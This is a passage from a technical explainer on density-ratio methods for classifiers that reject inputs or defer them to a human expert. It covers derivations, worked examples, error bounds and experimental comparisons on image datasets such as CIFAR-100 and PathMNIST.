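| MNIST, noisy | 97.88 | 99.89 | 98.00 | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85.31 | 92.25 | 85.84 | 92.22 |
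| OrganMNIST, noisy | 89.10 | 95.86 | 93.40 | 96.74 |
| OctMNIST, noisy | 91.89 | 97.17 | 93.42 | 95.49 |

The results for the chi-squared ratio and the Kullback–Leibler ratio never differed by more than 0.43 percentage points. Both ratios rank the inputs in the same order, apart from ties at zero, so the differences should come mainly from the thresholds tried, which gave slightly different coverages.

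The density ratios did better than every baseline in seven of the twelve rows. Their largest lead was on clean OrganMNIST, where the error rate on the kept images was about 3.5%, compared with 5.5% for the best baseline. A retrained model did best on clean MNIST and on four of the six noisy data sets. These leads were small except on noisy Gas Drift, where the retrained model led by 1.7 percentage points but also rejected slightly more inputs.

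Label noise also made the density-ratio rule less predictable. On the noisy versions of HAR and Gas Drift, its coverage had a standard deviation of 15 to 16 percentage points across the five cross-validation folds, compared with less than one point on the clean versions. Soen and colleagues suggest that a rule built on a model magnifies that model's variation.

Not every method reached the target coverage. On clean MNIST, the Kullback–Leibler rule kept 87% of the inputs, probably because the thresholds went no higher than one. At τ = 1, the rule rejects inputs with an estimated loss of at least −λ log Z, which is never above the average loss. If a network is almost certain about most digits, few inputs have a loss that high. Lowering λ lowers this cut-off, which fits the finding that smaller values of λ extended the results to lower coverages.

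The retrained models, by contrast, often could not keep enough inputs. On noisy Gas Drift, the closest they came to a 90% coverage target was 75% to 80%. When Soen and colleagues switched to smaller networks, the retrained models mostly worked only at coverages below 70%. A rule added to an existing model is therefore more practical when people can review only a few of the inputs.

Density-ratio rejection also takes much less computing time. On MNIST, fitting the density-ratio rejectors took about half an hour for all five folds. A single baseline took more than two hours for one fold at one rejection cost, so five folds at 50 rejection costs would take about 500 hours. Changing the coverage of a density-ratio rule only requires a new threshold.

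These comparisons have two weaknesses. Soen and colleagues chose the thresholds and costs on the test set to get close to the target coverage, so a user who sets them on other data may miss that target. More importantly, the baselines do not include a plain threshold on the calibrated model's entropy, which would reject the same inputs as the Kullback–Leibler ratio because the ratio is a decreasing function of the entropy. The experiments are good evidence for using calibrated entropy instead of these four baselines, but do not show that the ideal distribution improves on calibrated entropy alone.

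### Ideal distributions over inputs and labels

In 2025, Soen extended the idea from distributions over inputs to joint distributions over inputs and labels. The objective is the expected loss plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the joint distribution of the data. By the same derivation, each pair of an input and a label gets a weight proportional to e^(−ℓ(y, h(x))/λ). A rejection rule cannot use the label, so the last step averages the weights over the labels:

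r_joint(x) = E[e^(−ℓ(Y, h(x))/λ) | X = x]/Z_joint.

The original, marginal version averages the loss over the labels before taking the exponential, while the joint version takes the exponential first. Because the exponential is convex, the unnormalised joint weight is never smaller than the marginal one.

Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example have error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, with zero-one loss and λ = 1. An input with error probability ε has a marginal weight of e^(−ε) and a joint weight of 1 − ε + ε/e, or about 1 − 0.632ε.

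| Error probability | Marginal weight | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.937 |
| 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.747 |

A cost of 0.3 corresponds to a cut-off of e^(−0.3), or 0.741, on the marginal weight. The marginal rule rejects the second input, but the joint rule with the same cut-off keeps both, because it rejects an input only if the error probability is at least 0.41.

Soen finds the joint rule less aggressive in this sense, which depends on using the same threshold for both rules before normalisation. With the same threshold on the normalised ratios, the joint rule can reject more. For example, a rare third input that the model always gets wrong would have a ratio of 0.47 under the marginal rule and 0.44 under the joint rule, so only the joint rule would reject it at a threshold of 0.45. If the user tunes each threshold for the same coverage, the two rules reject the same inputs, because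 with zero-one loss both weights fall as the error probability rises.

With log loss, the order of rejection can change. When λ = 1, the joint weight is the sum over labels of the true probability times the model's probability. If the model's probabilities are right, the weight is 0.52 for picture A and 0.535 for picture B. The joint rule therefore rejects A first, although the marginal rule rejects B first. The joint order is better here if the aim is to avoid misclassifications.

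The two versions give the same ratios when the input determines the label, because there is then only one loss to average. Soen and colleagues (2026) note that the two objectives are equal in that case.

### The link to the Bhattacharyya divergence

Soen also considers a loss that ignores the uncertainty no model can remove. Let η_y be the true probability of label y at an input and η̂_y the model's probability. The loss is log(η_y/η̂_y), which is the model's log loss minus the log loss of a perfect model. The joint weight becomes

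Σ_y η_y · (η̂_y/η_y)^(1/λ) = Σ_y η_y^(1 − 1/λ) · η̂_y^(1/λ).

For λ above 1, this sum is the skewed Bhattacharyya coefficient. It equals one when the two sets of probabilities agree and falls towards zero as they differ more. Its negative logarithm is the skewed Bhattacharyya divergence, so the joint rule rejects an input when this divergence is large. With the same loss, the marginal rule rejects an input when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities to the true ones is large.

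Soen proves that the Bhattacharyya divergence is at most 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So if the joint rule uses a threshold κ and the marginal rule uses λκ, the marginal rule rejects every input that the joint rule rejects. The next table shows the difference for λ = 2 and a true probability of 0.75.

| Model's probability | Half the Kullback–Leibler divergence | Bhattacharyya divergence |
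|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

As the model's probability approaches one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without limit, but the Bhattacharyya divergence never exceeds 0.144, so the joint rule is much less sensitive to extreme overconfidence. In the marginal rule, the parameter λ changes only the threshold that corresponds to a given cost, whereas in the joint rule it changes the divergence itself and can change the order of the inputs.

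The result is theoretical, and the 2025 paper includes no experiments. The model's own probabilities cannot replace the true label probabilities, because both divergences would then be zero at every input. Anyone applying the rule would need a second, better source of label probabilities, such as a larger model.

With an ordinary loss, however, the joint version can avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. Each labelled example gives a value of e^(−ℓ(y, h(x))/λ), and the average of these values at an input is the joint weight. A classifier can therefore learn the joint ratio by separating the data from a copy weighted by these values, preferably using examples that the model was not trained on. The marginal weight cannot be learned this way, because the loss must be averaged at each input before taking the exponential, and most data sets have only one label per input. Soen and colleagues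 used this property of the joint version in 2026 to train deferral rules.

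## Training a classifier to decide when to defer to an expert

In 2026, Soen and colleagues also defined an ideal distribution for the expert. P is now the model's ideal distribution, which gives more weight to inputs on which the model has a low loss, and Q is the expert's. Their rule defers an input to the expert when its density under P is low relative to its density under Q. A classifier can learn the ratio of these two densities from labelled data that also record the expert's answers.

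### Comparing two ideal distributions

Let m(x) be the density of inputs in the data. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, each ideal distribution multiplies the data density by a weight and rescales the result:

p(x) = m(x) · w_h(x)/Z_h and q(x) = m(x) · w_g(x)/Z_g.

The weight w_h(x) depends on the losses of the model h, and w_g(x) on the losses of the expert g. The constants Z_h and Z_g are the averages of the two weights over the data. Soen and colleagues write γ for the strength of the penalty, which was λ in the single-model case, and call it the temperature. The model's weight has the same two versions as for rejection:

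- marginal: w_h(x) = e^(−L_h(x)/γ)
- joint: w_h(x) = E[e^(−ℓ(Y, h(x))/γ) | X = x]

The expert's weight replaces h with g. Dividing p by q cancels the data density, so

r(x) = (Z_g/Z_h) · w_h(x)/w_g(x),

and the rule defers x when r(x) ≤ τ.

The earlier deferral example had two types of scan. The next table gives their marginal ratios for zero-one loss and γ = 1, assuming that each type makes up half of the data.

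| Scan | Model wrong | Specialist wrong | w_h/w_g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 30% | 28% | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Other | 15% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

For a deferral cost of 0.05, the cut-off is e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95 for w_h/w_g and 1.03 for r. With either cut-off, the rule correctly keeps the blurry scans and defers the others.

### Deferral as a hypothesis test

Thresholding a density ratio is a likelihood-ratio test. The null hypothesis is that x came from the expert's ideal distribution, Q, and the alternative is that it came from the model's, P. The rule defers when the ratio is too small to reject the null hypothesis. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all rules that let the model answer a given share of inputs from Q, this one lets it answer the largest share of inputs from P.

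Soen and colleagues interpret the test as showing whether the model or the expert performs better at x, but this is true only relative to their average performance. If the expert's expected loss is 0.1 lower than the model's on every input, the two marginal ideal distributions are identical and r is one everywhere, because the normalising constants cancel the expert's advantage. In the table, r is above one for blurry scans even though the specialist is slightly better at them. A cut-off of one therefore has no special meaning, and in this example it corresponds to a deferral cost of about 0.08.

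The lemma also concerns deciding whether an input came from P or Q, whereas every real input comes from the data distribution. The test also minimises the cost of deferral when the weights are marginal, but not always when they are joint.

### Why the formula is not enough

Calculating r(x) from the formula requires the true label probabilities and the expert's output at x. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in cascades, where a model that uses less compute passes some inputs to one that uses more.

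One can estimate each model's chance of being right from its highest predicted probability, but this requires running the second model on every input, which saves no computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues use such rules only to measure how much a practical rule might gain. The estimates also depend on both models being calibrated, and a human expert may not give probabilities.

### From the ratio to a weighted loss

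The usual alternative is to train a classifier on samples from P and Q. We can't sample directly from either ideal distribution, but both are reweightings of the same data, so we can train the classifier on weighted examples instead.

Let ℓ₊(v) and ℓ₋(v) be the training loss for a score v on examples labelled +1 and −1. This loss trains the deferral rule, while the task loss ℓ measures the mistakes of the model and the expert. If a share π of the examples comes from P, the expected training loss of a scorer s is

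π · E_P[ℓ₊(s(X))] + (1 − π) · E_Q[ℓ₋(s(X))].

By the importance-weighting identity, this equals an average over the data:

E[(π/Z_h) · w_h(X) · ℓ₊(s(X)) + ((1 − π)/Z_g) · w_g(X) · ℓ₋(s(X))].

The normalising constants are unknown, but we are free to choose π. Setting π = Z_h/(Z_h + Z_g) makes both π/Z_h and (1 − π)/Z_g equal to 1/(Z_h + Z_g). This common factor does not affect which scorer is best, so we can drop it:

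E[w_h(X) · ℓ₊(s(X)) + w_g(X) · ℓ₋(s(X))].

Soen and colleagues call this the DR CPE loss, for density ratio and class-probability estimation. With this choice of π, the classifier's odds estimate w_h(x)/w_g(x), which differs from r(x) only by the constant factor Z_g/Z_h. Adjusting the threshold can account for this factor.

This step relies on the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because its normalising constant multiplies the weight. With the chi-squared penalty, the constant is added inside the weight and no choice of π removes it, so one would have to estimate separate constants for the model and the expert before training.

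The joint weights lead to one more simplification. Each is an average over the labels at x, and the training loss already averages over the data, so the observed label can replace the inner average:

E[e^(−ℓ(Y, h(X))/γ) · ℓ₊(s(X)) + e^(−ℓ(Y, g(X))/γ) · ℓ₋(s(X))].

Averaging this expression over labelled examples gives an unbiased estimate of the joint loss. As with rejection, the marginal weights do not allow this, because putting the observed loss into the marginal formula gives the joint version.

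### Training the rule

The whole method has five steps.

1. Collect labelled examples that the model was not trained on, with the model's and the expert's outputs for each.
2. Give each example the weights e^(−ℓ(y, h(x))/γ) and e^(−ℓ(y, g(x))/γ).
3. Enter each example twice, once labelled +1 with the model's weight and once labelled −1 with the expert's weight.
4. Fit a probabilistic classifier to the weighted examples, using only the input x.
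5. Choose a threshold on the scores that gives the desired coverage on validation inputs, and defer the inputs whose scores fall below it.

With zero-one loss and γ = 1, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one 1/e, or about 0.37. The last column of the next table is the probability that minimises the loss on a single such example.

| Who is right | Weight as +1 | Weight as −1 | Best probability of +1 |
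|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Only the model | 1 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Only the expert | 0.37 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The model can be right 60% of the time and the expert 90% of the time across a group of scans that the scorer cannot distinguish. The two figures cannot both hold for a single scan if each predictor always gives the same answer to it. If the two agree, they are equally likely to be right, and if they disagree, their chances of being right add up to at most 100%.

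In 100 such scans, the +1 copies have a total weight of 60 + 40/e, or 74.7, and the −1 copies 90 + 10/e, or 93.7. The best predicted probability is therefore 0.444, which gives odds of about 0.80. These values don't depend on how often the model and the expert fail on the same scans. The marginal ratio for the group, also before normalisation, is e^(−0.4)/e^(−0.1), or about 0.74.

The two classes overlap well in this example, which avoids a common cause of failure in density-ratio estimation. Every input belongs to both classes, and w_h/w_g always lies between 0.37 and 2.72. The deferral classifier doesn't need high accuracy, and it can't reach it because the correct probabilities all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. In general, if the task loss is at most B, the ratio lies between e^(−B/γ) and e^(B/γ), where γ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 in this example raises the upper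 limit to 22,000, and with an unbounded task loss such as log loss there is no limit.

### What training avoids and what it still needs

The observed labels determine the weights, so the method does not estimate the label probabilities. The scorer uses only x, so the expert does no work on an input before the rule decides. In Soen and colleagues' experiments, the scorer receives only the model's predicted class, its ten highest probabilities and their overall entropy. Two scans with the same values get the same decision, even if the specialist would do much better on one of them.

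A clinic that wants specialists to read 30% of scans instead of 20% only has to move the threshold. By contrast, a method that builds the deferral cost into its training loss may need a new rule for each cost.

The threshold can instead be set from a stated cost, by deferring when the odds are at most e^(−c/γ), or equivalently when the predicted probability is at most 1/(1 + e^(c/γ)). This cut-off is correct only if training uses the weights unchanged. If the software rescales the two classes to have equal total weight, the odds become an estimate of r(x), and the cut-off on the odds must be multiplied by Z_g/Z_h. A threshold chosen for a target coverage needs no correction.

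The main expense is the expert's answers. To train on 5,000 scans, a hospital needs a specialist to read each one, as well as a separate source of true diagnoses. With zero-one loss, the hospital only needs to know whether each answer was right. The scans should resemble those the rule will be used on, since Soen and colleagues warn that a shift in the data could make the rule much worse. They also should not come from the model's training set, where the model may be right far more often than on new patients.

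### The marginal rule is Chow's rule

With marginal weights and a shared temperature,

w_h(x)/w_g(x) = e^(−(L_h(x) − L_g(x))/γ).

This is at most e^(−c/γ) exactly when L_h(x) − L_g(x) ≥ c, which is Chow's rule for deferral. The corresponding threshold on r is τ = e^(−c/γ) · Z_g/Z_h. The proof is the same as the one Soen and colleagues gave for rejection in 2024, except that a difference between two losses replaces a single loss. The temperatures must be equal, because otherwise the rule would divide the model's loss and the expert's loss by different numbers and would no longer depend on L_h(x) − L_g(x).

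As with rejection, the temperature therefore does not affect which inputs the marginal rule defers at a given cost.

### The joint rule and the expert-tilted distribution

The joint rule is related to Chow's rule under a different distribution of labels. Define

Pr*(y | x) = Pr(y | x) · e^(−ℓ(y, g(x))/γ)/w_g(x).

These probabilities sum to one because the joint weight w_g(x) is the sum of their numerators. Soen and colleagues call the result the expert-tilted distribution. It raises the probability of labels on which the expert has a low loss and lowers the probability of the rest.

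Substituting the definition into the joint ratio gives

w_h(x)/w_g(x) = Σ_y Pr*(y | x) · e^(−[ℓ(y, h(x)) − ℓ(y, g(x))]/γ).

Let A*(x) be the average of ℓ(y, h(x)) − ℓ(y, g(x)) under the tilted probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

w_h(x)/w_g(x) ≥ e^(−A*(x)/γ).

If the joint rule defers x, the left-hand side is at most e^(−c/γ). The right-hand side is then also at most e^(−c/γ), so A*(x) ≥ c. The joint rule therefore defers only where Chow's rule would defer under the tilted distribution.

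The two rules can still disagree over a wide range of costs. Suppose the model classifies a lesion as benign, the specialist classifies it as malignant, and the true probability of malignancy is 0.6. With zero-one loss and γ = 1, the tilt raises that probability to 0.80. The specialist's advantage is 0.2 under the true probabilities and 0.61 under the tilted ones. The joint ratio is 0.83, so the joint rule defers if the cost is at most 0.19. For costs between 0.19 and 0.61, the tilted version of Chow's rule defers and the joint rule does not.

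Ordinary labelled data are enough to train the joint rule, which is a stronger argument for it than the one Soen and colleagues give. They argue that the tilt is useful in practice because it makes the rule respond most to uncertainty that the expert can resolve. But the ordinary Chow's rule for deferral already subtracts the expert's expected loss, and by definition it has the lowest average loss on the data.

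### When the joint rule defers the wrong inputs

For rejection, Soen showed that the joint rule never rejects more than the marginal rule when both use the same cut-off on the unnormalised weights. This does not hold for deferral, because averaging after the exponential raises both weights, so their ratio may rise or fall.

The next table compares the group from the earlier example with a harder group, again with zero-one loss and γ = 1. The cost of deferral is 0.25, which gives a cut-off of 0.779 for both ratios.

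| Group | Model right | Expert right | Expert's advantage | Marginal ratio | Joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.741 | 0.798 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.819 | 0.773 |

The marginal rule correctly defers A and keeps B. The joint rule does the opposite, and each wrong decision increases the loss by 0.05 per scan. In A, replacing the marginal weights with joint ones raises the model's weight by 11% and the expert's by 4%, so the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's rises. In B, the same change raises the model's weight by 6% and the expert's by 12%, so the ratio falls.

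Changing the threshold would not solve this, because the joint ratio ranks B above A. A clinic that could send only one group to its specialists would choose the wrong one, even with a perfectly trained classifier.

The joint and marginal weights are equal when the input determines both losses, so any difference between them comes from noisy labels, experts whose answers vary, or scorers that cannot distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

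### What a low training loss guarantees

A guarantee for the trained rule must account for a classifier that does not reach the lowest training loss and for the use of joint weights instead of marginal ones. Soen and colleagues' first bound covers both. It assumes a task loss between 0 and B, a shared temperature and a training loss that is never negative. The last assumption rules out LSIF and KLIEP.

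The training loss must also be strongly proper, a condition introduced by Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, to show that a low training loss leads to a good ranking. For some positive constant β, the excess loss at an input must be at least

(β/2) · (predicted probability − true probability)².

Agarwal shows that logistic, exponential and squared loss all qualify. For logistic loss, β is 4.

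Suppose the rule defers when the predicted probability is at most 1/(1 + e^(c/γ)). Its extra cost compared with Chow's rule then satisfies

extra cost ≤ K · √[(e^(B/γ)/β) · (excess joint loss + gap)],

where K depends on γ, B and c. The excess joint loss is the scorer's loss minus the lowest possible joint loss. The gap is the lowest possible joint loss minus the lowest possible marginal loss.

The proof has four steps.

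1. A wrong decision at x costs |L_h(x) − L_g(x) − c|, and a right one costs nothing extra. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived this for zero-one loss, and Soen and colleagues extend it to other task losses.
2. That cost is γ times the distance, in log-odds, between the correct marginal probability and the cut-off. It is therefore at most K times the distance between the probabilities themselves.
3. If the decision is wrong, the correct probability and the predicted one lie on opposite sides of the cut-off. The distance to the cut-off is then at most the error in the prediction.
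4. Because the training loss is strongly proper, the excess marginal loss bounds the average squared error. For any scorer, the marginal loss is at most the joint loss, so the excess marginal loss is at most the excess joint loss plus the gap.

Better training reduces the excess loss but not the gap. Soen and colleagues bound the gap by 1/(2γ²) times a weighted average of how much the model's and expert's losses vary at each input. This bound is zero if the input determines both losses, and the guarantee then becomes exact in the limit.

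The bound can be very loose. Suppose half the scans belong to group A and half to group B. With logistic loss and γ = 1, the gap is about 0.07, so the bound on the extra cost is about 1.1 for a scorer with no excess loss. The true extra cost is 0.05, which is also the largest extra cost any rule could have on these two groups.

Raising the temperature γ shrinks the gap roughly in proportion to 1/γ², but K grows in proportion to γ. These effects cancel once we take the square root of the gap, so the bound levels off above zero. At low temperatures, K and the factor e^(B/γ) both become very large.

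### An exact result with two temperatures

For zero-one loss, the joint rule can match Chow's rule exactly if the model and the expert have different temperatures. Let k_h = e^(−1/γ_h) and k_g = e^(−1/γ_g) be the weights of a wrong answer from the model and from the expert. If they are right with probabilities a_h and a_g, the joint weights are

w_h = k_h + (1 − k_h) · a_h and w_g = k_g + (1 − k_g) · a_g.

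The rule defers when w_h ≤ t · w_g for some cut-off t. Chow's rule defers when a_g − a_h ≥ c, so it gives the two accuracies equal importance. To match it, the joint rule must multiply a_h and a_g by the same number, which requires

t = (1 − k_h)/(1 − k_g).

Dividing the inequality w_h ≤ t · w_g by 1 − k_h then gives

a_g − a_h ≥ k_h/(1 − k_h) − k_g/(1 − k_g).

So the joint rule is Chow's rule if the right-hand side equals c. For any c and any expert temperature, exactly one model temperature satisfies this. If the two temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the joint rule is Chow's rule only when c is zero.

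With c = 0.25 and an expert temperature of 1, the model's temperature must be about 1.27 and the cut-off 0.86. The joint ratio is then 0.83 for group A and 0.91 for group B, so the rule correctly defers A and keeps B.

The bound for this case has no gap term:

extra cost ≤ (2/√β) · (1/(1 − k_h) + 1/(1 − k_g)) · √(excess joint loss).

For logistic loss and the temperatures in the example, the multiplier is about 3.4, so an excess loss of 0.0002 guarantees an extra cost below 0.05. Soen and colleagues also prove a bound for LSIF that has a smaller constant and does not use strong properness.

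The excess loss can be split into approximation, optimisation and estimation error. For standard neural networks, under suitable conditions, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n with n examples. The bound on the extra cost depends on the square root of this error, so it shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many examples.

The exact result applies to one cost at a time. At any other cut-off, the rule weights one of the two accuracies more heavily, so it no longer matches Chow's rule. Lowering the cost from 0.25 to 0.1 would require a model temperature of about 1.11, which changes the training weights, so the classifier must be refitted. Users can keep one scorer and move its threshold, but they keep the guarantee only if they retrain for each cost. Soen and colleagues' main experiments use one scorer with a shared temperature, and they leave a guarantee that covers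 many costs at once to future work.

### Choosing the temperature

At high temperatures, e^(−ℓ/γ) is close to 1 − ℓ/γ, so taking the exponential before or after averaging makes little difference, and the joint rule approaches Chow's rule. With a shared temperature of 5, for example, the joint rule makes the right decision for both A and B at a cost of 0.25. However, the classifier's correct probabilities are 0.486 for A and 0.489 for B, with the cut-off between them, and estimating them that precisely would take a great deal of data.

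As the temperature approaches zero under zero-one loss, the weight on wrong answers falls to zero. The best odds become a_h/a_g, the model's accuracy divided by the expert's, which is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. The rule then strongly favours deferring inputs on which the model is almost always wrong, even if the expert is rarely right about them.

Soen and colleagues use this limit to relate their loss to an earlier method. One of the rules that Jitkrittum and colleagues propose fits a regression to a target that is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of this target at x is a_g − a_h. At low temperature, the joint loss with squared training loss instead leads to a score of

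(a_h − a_g)/(a_h + a_g).

The numerator is the regression's quantity with its sign reversed, so low scores still favour deferral. Dividing by the denominator changes the order of the inputs, and A now scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5.

For zero-one loss, the regression therefore has a theoretical advantage over the joint loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it gives the correct ordering for every deferral cost, and it needs the same training data. Any reason to prefer the density-ratio loss must then come from its performance with limited data or its use with other task losses.

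### More than one expert

Soen and colleagues suggest that density ratios between several distributions could extend the method to several experts, but do not develop the idea. One could use the conversion from Yu and colleagues to train a multi-class classifier with one class for the model and one for each expert. Each labelled example would appear once per class, weighted by e^(−loss/γ) for that class's predictor, and the classifier's probabilities would be proportional to the joint weights.

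If the experts have different costs, the rule would multiply the weight of expert i by e^(−c_i/γ) and choose the predictor with the largest result. The rule must compare the experts' weights at the same input, so ranking the inputs separately for each expert would not be enough.

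## Judging a learned deferral rule against simpler rules

For zero-one loss, a regression that predicts who will be right has the theoretical advantage, so the case for the density-ratio loss depends on experiments. Soen and colleagues compared the rule learned with this loss to four others that also leave the trained model fixed. An older approach retrains the model and the deferral rule together.

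### What each alternative needs

The simplest rule defers when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a version for a series of models, which runs them in order and stops at the first one that is confident enough. The rule needs no training of its own, and they add that researchers have often found it about as good as more complex changes to training.

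Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), add a "defer" class to the model's labels. Let q_y(x) be the retrained model's probability for label y and q_defer(x) its probability for deferral. The loss on an example with true label y is −log q_y(x), plus −log q_defer(x) if the expert was right. If the expert is right with probability a_g and label y has probability η_y, the outputs that minimize the expected loss are η_y/(1 + a_g) for each label and a_g/(1 + a_g) for deferral. The system therefore defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the top label is. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) generalizes the cost of deferral to α if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed β for the consultation. With α = 1, β is the deferral cost c.

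Two-stage methods keep the trained model. In the version of Mao and colleagues' 2023 method that Soen and colleagues use, a scorer learns a number v(x), and the rule defers when v(x) is above zero. The loss on an example is

[model right] · e^v + ([expert right] − c) · e^(−v),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. If the model is right with probability a_h and a_g is above c, the best v satisfies e^(2v) = (a_g − c)/a_h. It is positive exactly when a_g − a_h > c, which is Chow's rule. At any other threshold, though, the rule ranks inputs by the ratio (a_g − c)/a_h instead of the difference. With c = 0.05, it would defer the earlier group B (model 10%, expert 30%) before group A (60% and 90%), although the expert's advantage is larger in A.

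The last two rules use regression, following Kag and colleagues (2022) and Jitkrittum and colleagues. Difference regression predicts the target of 1, 0 or −1 described earlier. The expert-confidence rule predicts the expert's highest class probability from the model's output, and defers when the model's confidence is low compared with this prediction.

| Method | What it trains | Data on the expert |
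|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Nothing | None |
| Defer class | The whole model | Its answers, with true labels |
| Two-stage loss | A scorer | Whether it was right |
| Difference regression | A scorer | Whether it was right |
| Expert-confidence rule | A scorer | Its probabilities, without true labels |
| Density-ratio loss | A scorer | Its loss on each example |

### When a confidence threshold is enough

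For zero-one loss, the best rule ranks inputs by the expert's advantage, a_g − a_h, while a confidence threshold ranks them by an estimate of a_h alone. The two rankings agree if the expert's advantage always shrinks as the model's confidence grows. This holds for an expert who is right 90% of the time on every input, and for one whose error rate is half the model's on every input. A larger network trained on the same data often comes close to the second case.

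This pattern does not hold for a specialist, whose accuracy depends more on the subject of the image than on how difficult the image is for the model. A confidence threshold sends the specialist every difficult image, including those outside the specialty. The pattern can also fail when the inputs shift, either because the model stays confident on unfamiliar images or because the expert is more accurate on the new images than on the old ones.

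### The small-image experiments

Soen and colleagues used CIFAR-100, PathMNIST (colon tissue, nine classes) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven classes). The model and the expert were both ResNets, a standard type of image network, with 8 to 56 layers. They trained the deferral rules on clean held-out images (5,000 for CIFAR-100, about 10,000 for PathMNIST and about 1,000 for DermaMNIST). Every learned rule was a small network whose only input was the model's output probabilities.

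They also corrupted the training data in three ways. For label noise, they gave random labels to the images in 10 of the 100 classes. In the long-tail setting, they kept 500 images in each of 25 classes and 50 in each of the other 75. These two corruptions affected both the model and the expert. In the specialist setting, they trained the expert on all the images in its specialty (tumour-related tissue or melanocytic lesions) but only 20% of the others, and trained the model on all the images.

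The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the model alone and the expert alone, derived from the reported figures for random deferral.

| Setting | Layers (model, expert) | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 14, 56 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 8, 32 | 60.6 | 67.9 |
| PathMNIST, clean | 8, 14 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, label noise | 14, 56 | 57.2 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100, long tail | 8, 32 | 39.7 | 44.1 |
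| PathMNIST, specialist | 8, 14 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| DermaMNIST, specialist | 8, 8 | 76.0 | 72.4 |

The density-ratio (DR) rules used squared training loss and a temperature of 0.5 for both the model and the expert. The two versions had different task losses. One used generalised cross-entropy (GCE), an existing loss designed for noisy labels. The other used a soft version of zero-one loss, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

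The accuracy of the combined system at a deferral rate of 25% was as follows.

| Setting | Random | Confidence | Two-stage | Difference | Expert confidence | DR, GCE | DR, soft zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean (14, 56) | 66.24 | 68.47 | 67.39 | 68.50 | 68.53 | 68.54 | 68.54 |
| CIFAR-100, clean (8, 32) | 62.45 | 65.11 | 64.36 | 65.31 | 65.15 | 65.23 | 65.43 |
| PathMNIST, clean | 85.32 | 87.03 | 87.31 | 87.06 | 87.04 | 87.08 | 87.06 |
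| CIFAR-100, label noise | 57.86 | 59.76 | 58.98 | 60.24 | 59.95 | 59.98 | 60.47 |
| CIFAR-100, long tail | 40.82 | 41.84 | 41.54 | 43.91 | 42.10 | 43.00 | 43.51 |
| PathMNIST, specialist | 84.55 | 87.08 | 87.64 | 84.94 | 87.09 | 87.05 | 86.23 |
| DermaMNIST, specialist | 75.06 | 75.66 | 74.14 | 76.43 | 76.41 | 76.46 | 76.45 |

These are the results at a rate of 50%.

| Setting | Random | Confidence | Two-stage | Difference | Expert confidence | DR, GCE | DR, soft zero-one |
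|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean (14, 56) | 67.29 | 70.16 | 68.41 | 69.93 | 70.13 | 70.12 | 70.07 |
| CIFAR-100, clean (8, 32) | 64.27 | 68.17 | 66.74 | 67.91 | 68.24 | 68.18 | 68.19 |
| PathMNIST, clean | 85.65 | 86.66 | 87.05 | 86.75 | 86.84 | 86.85 | 86.87 |
| CIFAR-100, label noise | 58.51 | 61.32 | 60.05 | 61.23 | 61.41 | 61.26 | 61.31 |
| CIFAR-100, long tail | 41.92 | 43.91 | 42.87 | 45.63 | 43.88 | 44.86 | 45.08 |
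| PathMNIST, specialist | 84.12 | 85.95 | 86.02 | 84.58 | 87.05 | 86.96 | 86.33 |
| DermaMNIST, specialist | 74.16 | 73.32 | 73.50 | 76.40 | 75.54 | 76.10 | 76.14 |

On clean data, a confidence threshold did nearly as well as any other rule. On the first CIFAR-100 pair, it was the best rule at a 50% deferral rate, where the combined system also beat the expert alone. Collecting the expert's answers to train a learned rule would not be worthwhile there.

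Deferring by confidence did badly in the long-tail and DermaMNIST settings. On DermaMNIST, it was worse than deferring at random at deferral rates of 50% and 75%. The model is probably least sure about the rarer lesions, so this rule would defer them to the specialist, which has hardly seen them.

### Competitive, and more robust

Soen and colleagues describe their losses as competitive with the other methods and more robust. Their full results cover seven settings at seven deferral rates from 5% to 75%, for a total of 49 comparisons. The next table shows how often each rule had the highest average accuracy, including ties, and its largest shortfall from the best rule.

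| Rule | Times best, of 49 | Largest shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference regression | 16 | 2.8 |
| DR, soft zero-one | 11 | 1.5 |
| Expert-confidence rule | 8 | 1.8 |
| Two-stage loss | 7 | 3.5 |
| DR, GCE | 6 | 0.9 |
| Confidence threshold | 5 | 3.6 |

The table supports both claims. The GCE version was seldom the best rule but was never more than a point behind the best. Difference regression was the best rule most often, including at all seven rates in the long-tail setting. It failed on the PathMNIST specialist, where its accuracy stayed close to the model's own 85% as the deferral rate rose to 25%. It must have deferred mostly images on which the model and the expert did equally well. Soen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause.

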